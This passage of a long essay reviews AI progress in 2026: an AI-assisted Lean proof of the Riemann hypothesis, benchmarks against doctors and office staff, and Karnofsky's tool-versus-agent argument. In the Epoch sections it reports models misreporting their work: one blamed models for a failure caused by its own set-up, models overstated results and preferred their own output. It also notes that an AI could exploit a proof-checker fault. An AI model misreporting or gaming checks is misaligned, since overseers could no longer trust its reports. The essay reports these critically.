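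In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing open problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Alpöge said that a publicly available Claude model then reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. The reproduction makes it less likely that OpenAI's results depended on private data or skilful prompting. However, both companies could have collected the same source from the web, and someone would still need to compare the two sets of proofs carefully.

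Mossel has a stronger argument about how much credit a system deserves. A result can be new to mathematics even if people supplied most of the ideas, and only a full record of the prompts can show how much they supplied. OpenAI's description of the Navier–Stokes effort is fairly detailed, but it is a summary by an interested party. OpenAI did address one of Mossel's complaints in the October release by stating roughly how many problems the model had attempted and how many it had solved.

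### Does recombination count as discovery?

A defender of the search view can accept that these theorems are new and still object that the systems only recombined known techniques. The proofs give this objection some support. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta-function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, although it also proves a new sieve (a tool for estimating how many numbers remain when certain multiples are removed).

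But mathematicians have long worked in the same way. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003 by completing a programme that Richard Hamilton had begun two decades earlier, and nobody regards the proof as just a search of Hamilton's papers. Hamilton's idea was to let a curved space smooth itself out, much as heat spreads through metal, and Perelman worked out how to control the places where this process breaks down.

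The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers applies the same standard to the unit-distance result. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he grants that OpenAI's model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Nobody has credited the solution itself to a human, though, and Gowers thinks nobody should. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, states that credit should go to people, not automated systems. One can agree with the declaration about who should receive credit and take responsibility, and still accept that no person had found the counterexample.

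Whether a combination of known methods counts as a discovery depends on how hard it was to find. Number theorists had both of the methods behind the zeta-function proof and strong reasons to want the result. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the Riemann hypothesis itself. If experts had the methods for years and didn't see that they could be combined, then the model's recombination of them is still a discovery.

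Another test of a proof is whether other mathematicians can use it. A commenter on Computational Complexity complained that the Navier–Stokes proof solved the problem without advancing the science, and another replied that Perelman's techniques had further applications. By this test, the early signs for the AI results are good. Lei and Ren reused two ideas from the Navier–Stokes proof within three months. At least one later paper builds on the zeta-function result, and four other papers in the October release cite it.

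Some problems may need more than new combinations of known ideas. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly find the answer to every question whose answer it can quickly check. Lance Fortnow, who writes for Computational Complexity, expects any solution to be surprising because the usual tools won't work. If a machine solved the problem, it would be very hard to maintain that machines only recombine existing knowledge. A failure would show much less, since people have also failed to solve it.

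People also chose the problems in all these cases, and most had been famous for decades, so none of these results meets Hassabis's harder test of coming up with a question worth asking. To pose a good conjecture, a mathematician has to judge what would be interesting if true, and a computer cannot check that judgement the way it checks a proof.

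## Machine results that people can check but not yet follow

OpenAI published its September and October results as written arguments, many with a Lean version as well. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026 existed only in Lean. IANS (2026) describes the release as a four-page note and nearly 17.4 million lines of code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

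Computers have confirmed that the proof is correct, but nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain all of it. That makes it the best case so far for the claim that machines understand more than people do. Specialists could follow MYCIN's rules and Co-Scientist's hypotheses.

### What the hypothesis states

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so near a million about one in 14 is. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis by imagining that each number x is randomly prime with probability 1/ln x. Adding these probabilities for the numbers up to a million gives about 78,627 expected primes. The actual number is 78,498, which is 129 fewer.

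A random process usually misses its expected total by no more than something like the square root of the number of trials, which here is 1,000. The Riemann hypothesis states that the primes never miss by much more than that, however far one counts. (The exact limit is the square root multiplied by a factor that grows very slowly.)

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results by assuming it was true, and that the proof now confirms them all. Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised version, which implies similar regularity for primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as those ending in 7.

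### Why a small program can check 17 million lines

A Lean proof is a chain of small deductions that starts from definitions and a few axioms. Each new statement comes with an exact derivation from earlier ones, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks that derivation against a fixed set of logical rules. If the chain already contains proofs that no even number above 2 is prime and that 10 is an even number above 2, the rules allow the conclusion that 10 is not prime. If someone uses the same two proofs to conclude that 11 is not prime, the kernel rejects the step, because the proof about 10 doesn't show that 11 is even.

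The kernel checks each step separately and needs no information about its purpose. A longer proof therefore takes more time to check but doesn't require more trust. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the steps. People still have to make sure that the kernel works and that the final statement means what it should.

In this case the final statement is short: all the relevant zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, a paper from early 2025, had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so nobody wrote the statement to suit this proof.

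Eight days before the release, Buzzard had set out the standard tests for AI-written Lean proofs as four questions. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported a day after the release that the proof passed on all four:

1. Does the formal statement match the one mathematicians have in mind? Alpöge used Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
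2. Does Lean process all the code without errors? Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found no errors in any of the 175,187 files, and dozens of other people also compiled them successfully.
3. Does the code prove that statement? A long program could redefine a term along the way and so make the theorem trivial. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.
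4. Does the proof exploit a fault in the kernel? Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, also accepted it.

Past faults in Lean's kernel have allowed proofs that 0 equals 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such a fault. A second checker helps because it is unlikely to have the same fault. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separately written kernel called nanoda on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on, and it found no errors. Another checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and that formal proof relies on set theory. In Sutherland's test, con-leche took just over three minutes. The only problems were technical. For example, five files exceeded another checker's limit on computing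 steps, but they passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions critics who found intermediate definitions in the code that had no real content. Such definitions make the code harder to learn from, but they can't make the theorem false, because the kernel checks everything the theorem depends on and the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions.

### Who supplied the ideas

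Alpöge says he chose the direction and Claude found many of the later steps. The proof is based on a technique that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, which reduces to counting the points on a curve over a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a function that is zero several times over at each of these points. In the simplest case, the function is a polynomial of degree d, which has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero m times over at each of N points, N can't be larger than d/m. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 that is zero ten times over at each point can have at most 100 such points.

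A repeated zero of a function can be detected from its derivatives, which are zero at the same place. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Stepanov's technique had no obvious equivalent for the primes. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem, and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real one. This led him and Claude to chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another in a different setting, and each lift in the chain stands in for one repetition of a zero. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians.

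Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, and he had the proof by mid-November. The later stages took him outside his speciality. For the parts that relied on Claude's expertise, he used a machine-written summary and warned that his paraphrase of it might make no sense. Quanta Magazine reports that experts in the field could not make sense of his outline. One told the magazine that the Lean version was the only reason to take it seriously.

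Quanta Magazine also notes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. A specialist set the approach, and the model produced much of what remains unexplained. This account of who did what comes mainly from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude.

Alpöge had a version of the proof in ordinary language but thought it was too unreadable to release. He said it was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages, which would still take about 16 years to read at ten pages a day. Much of it was padding, such as the first theorem's opening observation that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2.

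### The first two weeks of explanation

Mathematicians began mapping the argument on the day of the release. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components, which form one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it:

1. The estimate puts an upper limit on a weighted count of primes. The limit holds throughout certain ranges of numbers, and there are such ranges as far out as one likes. A range that starts at 10,000 runs to 10,000^(3/2), or one million.
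2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the centre line, the weighted count would break this limit in some range. There is therefore no such zero.
3. By symmetry there is none to the left either, so all the relevant zeros lie on the line.

Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a guide to the proof with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. He posted a 164-page first version the day after the release and a 265-page second version a day later. The guide covers only the original hypothesis, which Rubinstein aims to present in the style of classical number theory. It derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over primes and their powers and from two other estimates that it proves from published theorems.

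The guide reduces the proof of the upper limit to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code has no gap at this point, so the hypotheses give no reason to doubt the theorem, but they show which parts of the argument still need a human-readable explanation.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. More than 98% of the original code was unnecessary, much as Alpöge had guessed. Rubinstein checked the shorter proof with six kernels, and all accepted it.

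| Version | Size | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof, 20 November | About 17 million lines | The original and generalised hypotheses |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | The original hypothesis, if thirteen further hypotheses hold |
| Shortened Lean proof, compact edition, 25 November | About 76,000 lines | The same theorems as the original Lean proof |
| Shortened Lean proof, readable edition, 25 November | About 300,000 lines | The same theorems as the original Lean proof |

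The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one because it spells out its steps, which can make a proof easier to follow. It would fill about 6,000 pages at 50 lines to a page. Mathematicians have worked with longer proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which took many authors decades and runs to well over 10,000 journal pages.

By 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne was able to give a talk on the proof in Cambridge, which hundreds of mathematicians attended, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians disagree about how long a full understanding will take. Alpöge expects massive simplifications soon. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity,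 and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expects "digestion" to take some time, but adds that mathematicians can at least ask a human author for help. Aaronson thinks that explaining and reconstructing the ideas will probably take years.

Long proofs have sometimes become much shorter. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. It was nearly complete, but most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages.

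The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than Buzzard. They argue that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it, so Alpöge's code doesn't qualify. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the code establishes that the hypothesis is true either way. But they are right that mathematicians want more than to know the hypothesis is true. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, calls proofs a proxy for the real goal of human understanding, and proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation" as well as for a new proof.

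### Masullo's human-written draft

A few hours after Alpöge's release, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been studying it for months, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. IANS reports that the proof can't be accepted until these are resolved, and Number 10 quotes Conrad describing the manuscript as "undergoing major revision".

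Specialists can read Masullo's draft and still not know whether it works. Mathematicians usually become confident in a proof by understanding it, but they had good reason to be confident in Alpöge's proof before they understood it. A lack of understanding therefore no longer implies doubt about the result.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a more direct test of whether people can learn what a machine has worked out for itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas inside AlphaZero's network, which represents each position as a long list of numbers. They searched for patterns in these numbers that distinguished the lines of play the program preferred from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

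To find concepts that people might not already have, they then kept only the candidates that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. They also tested whether a weaker version of the program could learn each concept from example positions and apply it to new ones, and dropped the concepts it could not learn.

In the final experiment, four grandmasters chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and then chose moves in new positions. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the new positions than in the first set, though some improved much more than others.

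The result suggests that the best players in the world can learn a concept that is new to them. It is not strong evidence, because there were only four players and no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with that kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues also discarded the concepts that a weaker program couldn't learn. This filter favoured a positive result, and it means the experiment can't show whether AlphaZero has other concepts that no person could learn.

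### Too long, badly written or beyond human grasp

People may fail to follow a correct result because it is too long, because it is badly written, or because the human mind can't grasp it, however well somebody explains it. Shortening and rewriting can fix the first two problems, so only the third would put a machine's understanding permanently out of reach.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people could in principle understand any explanation a machine can understand. A general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that understanding something is also a matter of running the right program, and that human brains are general-purpose in this sense. People may be too slow or forget too much, but they can make up for this with notes, computers and more time.

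The philosopher Colin McGinn argued for the opposite conclusion in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A monkey can't form the concept of an electron, and more time or better teaching wouldn't help. McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to anything it can't form the concepts to understand. Human minds are also products of evolution, so he sees no reason to expect them to be able to understand everything. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He thinks this has a natural explanation, but that neither looking inward nor studying the brain can give people the concepts they need to grasp it.

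Deutsch can reply that monkeys are a poor comparison because people crossed a threshold that monkeys did not, after which they could create explanations of any kind. The weaker step in his argument is the inference that someone who can carry out any computation can also understand what it establishes. With enough paper and a much longer life, a person could carry out every step of Lean's check by hand. That person would know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but might have no better idea why.

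McGinn's argument is hard to apply to this proof, however. The Lean code uses only definitions that people wrote and combinations of them, and its main tools are known ones. On a very early look, Tao thought the proof drew on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of results and conjectures that connect number theory with highly symmetric functions. The neuroscientist Zador notes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. The obstacle may instead be that very few people know all the fields the proof uses, which is serious, but mathematicians can deal with it by dividing the work.

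Excessive length and bad writing therefore explain the evidence so far much better than a limit of the human mind does. Within five days, Sernau and colleagues had removed nearly all the code, and Rubinstein had narrowed the unexplained part of the original hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms. People would probably not have made such quick progress on an argument beyond human grasp. But two weeks is a very short time, and people usually explain the easiest parts of a proof first. The hard estimate would become evidence for McGinn's view if specialists had a short, well-written proof of it and still couldn't say, after years of work, why it was true or use its ideas elsewhere.

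Even if Deutsch is right, his argument sets no limit on how long understanding will take. Aaronson wonders how many more such results will appear while mathematicians are still working on this one. If machines produce important proofs every month and people need years to absorb each one, the amount of mathematics that nobody understands will keep growing, even though people could understand any single proof.

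## Tests against educated people on broad work

The Riemann hypothesis is one problem in one subject, so a system that helped to prove it may still be worse than an ordinary office worker at reading a chart or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. To compare machines with educated people, researchers have to test the machines on many kinds of work, and preferably give people the same work.

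### The well-educated adult as a standard

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, and Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, both co-wrote the paper.

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and made each worth 10% of a total score, on which 100% would mean AGI. Psychologists built the theory from more than a century of mental tests. They gave people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. If people who remember stories well also remember word pairs well, but are no quicker than others at comparing shapes, then memory and speed are probably separate abilities.

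| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information for a short time | 2% | 4% |
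| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each ability is divided into narrower parts, each worth a share of the points. Common sense, for instance, is worth 2% of the total, and a tester might check it by asking what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. There is no fixed list of questions, and anyone can assess a model by hand with the best tests available. This makes it hard for developers to train for particular questions, but two testers may well give different scores.

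Each ability counts for at most 10% of the total score. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in it. The score can therefore show how many of an educated person's abilities a machine still lacks, but not how far it exceeds anyone. A high total can also hide a serious gap. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90%, although a person who couldn't form new memories would struggle in almost any job.

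*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several definitions of AGI and credits this one with using well-established tests and a precise comparison group. It adds that psychologists did not design the theory to judge machines, and that Hendrycks and colleagues chose for themselves how to adapt the tests and weight the results. The weights make some difference. Counting long-term memory storage twice would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to 52%.

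Both models are now out of date, and the zero for memory storage may be too. That score corresponds to one of the two weaknesses Legg named in December 2025, learning new skills over a long period. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. This is progress, but ten rounds of one game are a much easier test than remembering a colleague's correction for a year.

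### Microsoft's comparison with doctors

In October 2026 Microsoft announced a study in *Science* under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. The agents ask questions about a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis, weighing what each test might reveal against its cost.

The hardest cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had also supplied the cases for INTERNIST-1, the program that did worse than the hospital's doctors. 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news article, that the diagnostic tool MAI-DxO did much better than doctors, diagnosing 83% of 304 cases correctly. Doctors who could use textbooks and search the internet diagnosed 36%, and doctors without these aids 22%. On more typical cases, from admissions to American emergency departments,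 the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

Microsoft had reported similar results before. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) put the system's accuracy at up to 85%, more than four times that of experienced physicians. Against doctors with reference materials, the advantage on the hardest cases is about 2.3 times. This comparison is fairer because doctors look things up at work.

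The emergency cases are probably better evidence than the journal's. The journal chooses cases because they are unusual, and a general doctor may never see most of the diseases in them. It also publishes them, so some of the answers may have been in a model's training data. Records of ordinary emergency admissions are less likely to have been published with a discussion of the diagnosis.

The doctors were generalists who worked alone. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, and that the study did not include them. Сизов also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This matters for the no-ceiling view because they are general-purpose models. Microsoft did not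 have to write disease profiles by hand, as the builders of INTERNIST-1 had to.

A simulated case leaves out much of a doctor's work. The answers come from a record in which other doctors wrote down what they thought was relevant. A real patient may forget a symptom or lie about drinking, and a doctor in the room may notice something that nobody thought to ask about. Each case also has a known diagnosis, so the study gives little evidence of how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in somebody who is just tired. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

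MAI-DxO clearly exceeds an educated person in breadth, and on these cases it also exceeds a general doctor. But as in the MYCIN trial, specialists had already reached the right answers, so the study's results are consistent with the view that machine intelligence is a tool for searching existing knowledge.

### Easy questions, asked many times

A very capable system can still make mistakes that a child would not. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four closely related versions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

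Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also used the six tries to calculate how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

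GPT-6.2 Astra's fall from 98% to 92% comes mostly from repeated failures on the same few questions rather than from random errors. If its errors were independent, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions, and right all four times on 97.5%, so it almost always fails about 11 of the 544 questions and almost never fails the rest. Weaker models are less consistent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

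Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because in nearly every group they answer at least one of the four versions correctly. This standard is generous, since a model that counts the mugs correctly in three pictures but never in the fourth would meet it without showing that it can count them in the fourth.

The exam is also harder for models than everyday questions would be, because the researchers kept a question only if an earlier model had failed it at least once and at least three of four people had solved the original version. Even after this selection, the people were right only 91% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. Nobody tested whether people are consistent. A person who makes unrelated mistakes on 9% of questions would get four in a row right only 68% of the time.

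The exam does show that models and people find different things hard. People did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on pictures, while models did the reverse. Visual mistakes, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Giving a model longer to think helped little with these. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its consistency score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only three on vision. Reasoning about pictures was the other weakness that Legg named, and models newer than those of 2025 clearly still have it.

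### Office work at Epoch AI

Most jobs consist of tasks that take hours and have no single right answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff marked the output against the requirements they would use for a colleague's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

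Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. Someone still has to find and fix the errors, which may take almost as long as doing the task. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and worst on tasks that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few words, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, whereas an attentive research assistant would probably have suspected the set-up first.

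In November Epoch tested six models, including two newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the usual benchmarks missed a large difference in how well they do real work. Models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which makes it risky to let them check their own work.

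The score of zero partly reflects how Epoch chooses tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If staff remove each task that a model masters, the set will always consist of tasks that models fail. The result is good evidence that models can't yet replace Epoch's researchers, but it doesn't show that models can do none of the researchers' work.

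### Research without an answer to look up

Two further studies tested whether models could do AI research by themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to specialised chips. The agents could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

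The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired failing machines and produced complete papers, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. One agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no working signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

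The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, including copies of the same model, and the reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither changed its basic approach after the first ten hours. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

This evidence covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading a machine's work. They may also have favoured their own way of answering the question. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults, so they were not unique to Claude. But the standard was high, since an educated person from outside the field could not have done the engineering, let alone written a paper fit for the conference.

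In a more measurable test, Epoch asked models to invent an AI training method that would match a recent human invention they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments costing thousands of dollars, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. The same kind of contamination spoils many experiments with historical models.

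A published method is one of the more successful of the many ideas people tried, so most human researchers given the same problem might also have fallen short of it. Without their results, it is hard to tell from the 15% figure how models compare with people. The figure does suggest that success on famous mathematical problems has not yet carried over to inventing training methods.

### Is this the old brittleness?

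Some mistakes on Humanity's First Exam closely resemble the brittleness that McCarthy found in expert systems. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or overlooked a crucial change to a familiar puzzle and solved the original. The search view predicts such mistakes, because the model has retrieved an answer to a different question. When they were wrong, Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%.

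On questions about pictures, the models of 2026 usually fail one version and solve the other three, whereas MYCIN would have failed every cholera patient in the same way. In one group of four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one but had little trouble with the others. Often the answer is off by one, or the object in question is partly hidden. The models evidently have the concept of counting, so the problem is more likely to be how they process images. People also misread certain pictures in predictable ways, as optical illusions show, but not the same pictures that the models misread.

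Brittleness doesn't explain the rejected research papers either. The agents were working on AI, a subject they know well, and their own reviews listed the main faults, whereas MYCIN could not have listed cholera among its weaknesses. The agents lacked the judgement to see which criticism was fatal and when to start again. One plausible cause is that developers train models largely on tasks with checkable answers, and nobody has a quick way to check whether a line of research is worth pursuing. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might eventually provide one. But both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

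The simpler weaknesses are shrinking fast from one generation of models to the next, which suggests that they don't come from a permanent limit. Claude Fable's consistency score on the exam rose from 50% in version 5.1 to 74% in version 5.2, and GPT Astra's rose from 83% in version 6 to 92% in version 6.2. Mollick (2026), who used Fable 5.2 before its release, judged it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* and thought its remaining gaps were no longer about simple errors. That slightly overstates the progress on pictures, but it agrees with Epoch's finding that judgement is the larger problem at work.

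Progress on judgement is harder to establish. Fable's score on Epoch's tasks rose by 17 points between October and November, while Astra's did not rise. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities AI research depends on are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Later models may therefore not show the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found in the models of mid-2026.

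### What forecasters infer

Some well-informed people expect these gaps to close within a few years. Nobody can check their forecasts yet, and the forecasts are based largely on the same test results, so they are weaker evidence than the tests.

Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His standard is what people can typically do, so the errors with pictures are directly relevant to his estimate. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is bolder because his standard for AGI is higher. Both men can see systems that their company has not released, but they have a professional interest in its success.

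Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had progressed in mathematics. The weak point in this inference is that a computer can check a proof, whereas the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at decisions that no computer could check for them.

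The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. This conflicts with Legg's forecast less than it appears to, because a system could do what people typically can and still leave much work to them. Epoch's results illustrate how that might happen, since a model that meets 82% of a task's requirements still needs somebody to finish it.

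Before sharing their results, Kirgis and colleagues also asked 12 collaborators to predict how the agents would do. The median collaborator gave the papers a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, which was reasonable. But nine of the 11 who answered a question about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, and the agents resolved all but one of the errors.

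## Whether capable systems stay tools or become agents

Whether a system is a tool depends only on how much it does on its own, which is separate from how much it understands. A chess engine can beat every grandmaster, but all it does is display a move. The AI agents that failed to write a good research paper still chose and ran hundreds of experiments without asking anyone.

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that works on AI safety, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the means a system has to act. Each is a matter of degree. A thermostat, for example, has a target and a switch but almost no intelligence. A tool can also understand far more than its user, so whether capable systems stay tools depends largely on what people choose to build.

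### A map that does not drive

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that developers could keep even AGI as a tool. The institute, a charity that worried about superintelligent AI, expected such an AI to pursue a goal and wanted to make sure the goal was a good one. Karnofsky criticised it for neglecting the tool design, which he thought was safer.

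His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and see another. The program has no goal of getting anyone onto a particular road, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given their data. The tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and the main alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the action can leave out the action, however clever the calculation is. They could do this with nearly all existing software, so he expected AGI to work the same way by default.

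He answered three objections:

- An AI that improves itself might have to be an agent. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool.
- A tool might need to act in order to collect data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend what to collect next, and that people could give it more freedom as they gained experience with it.
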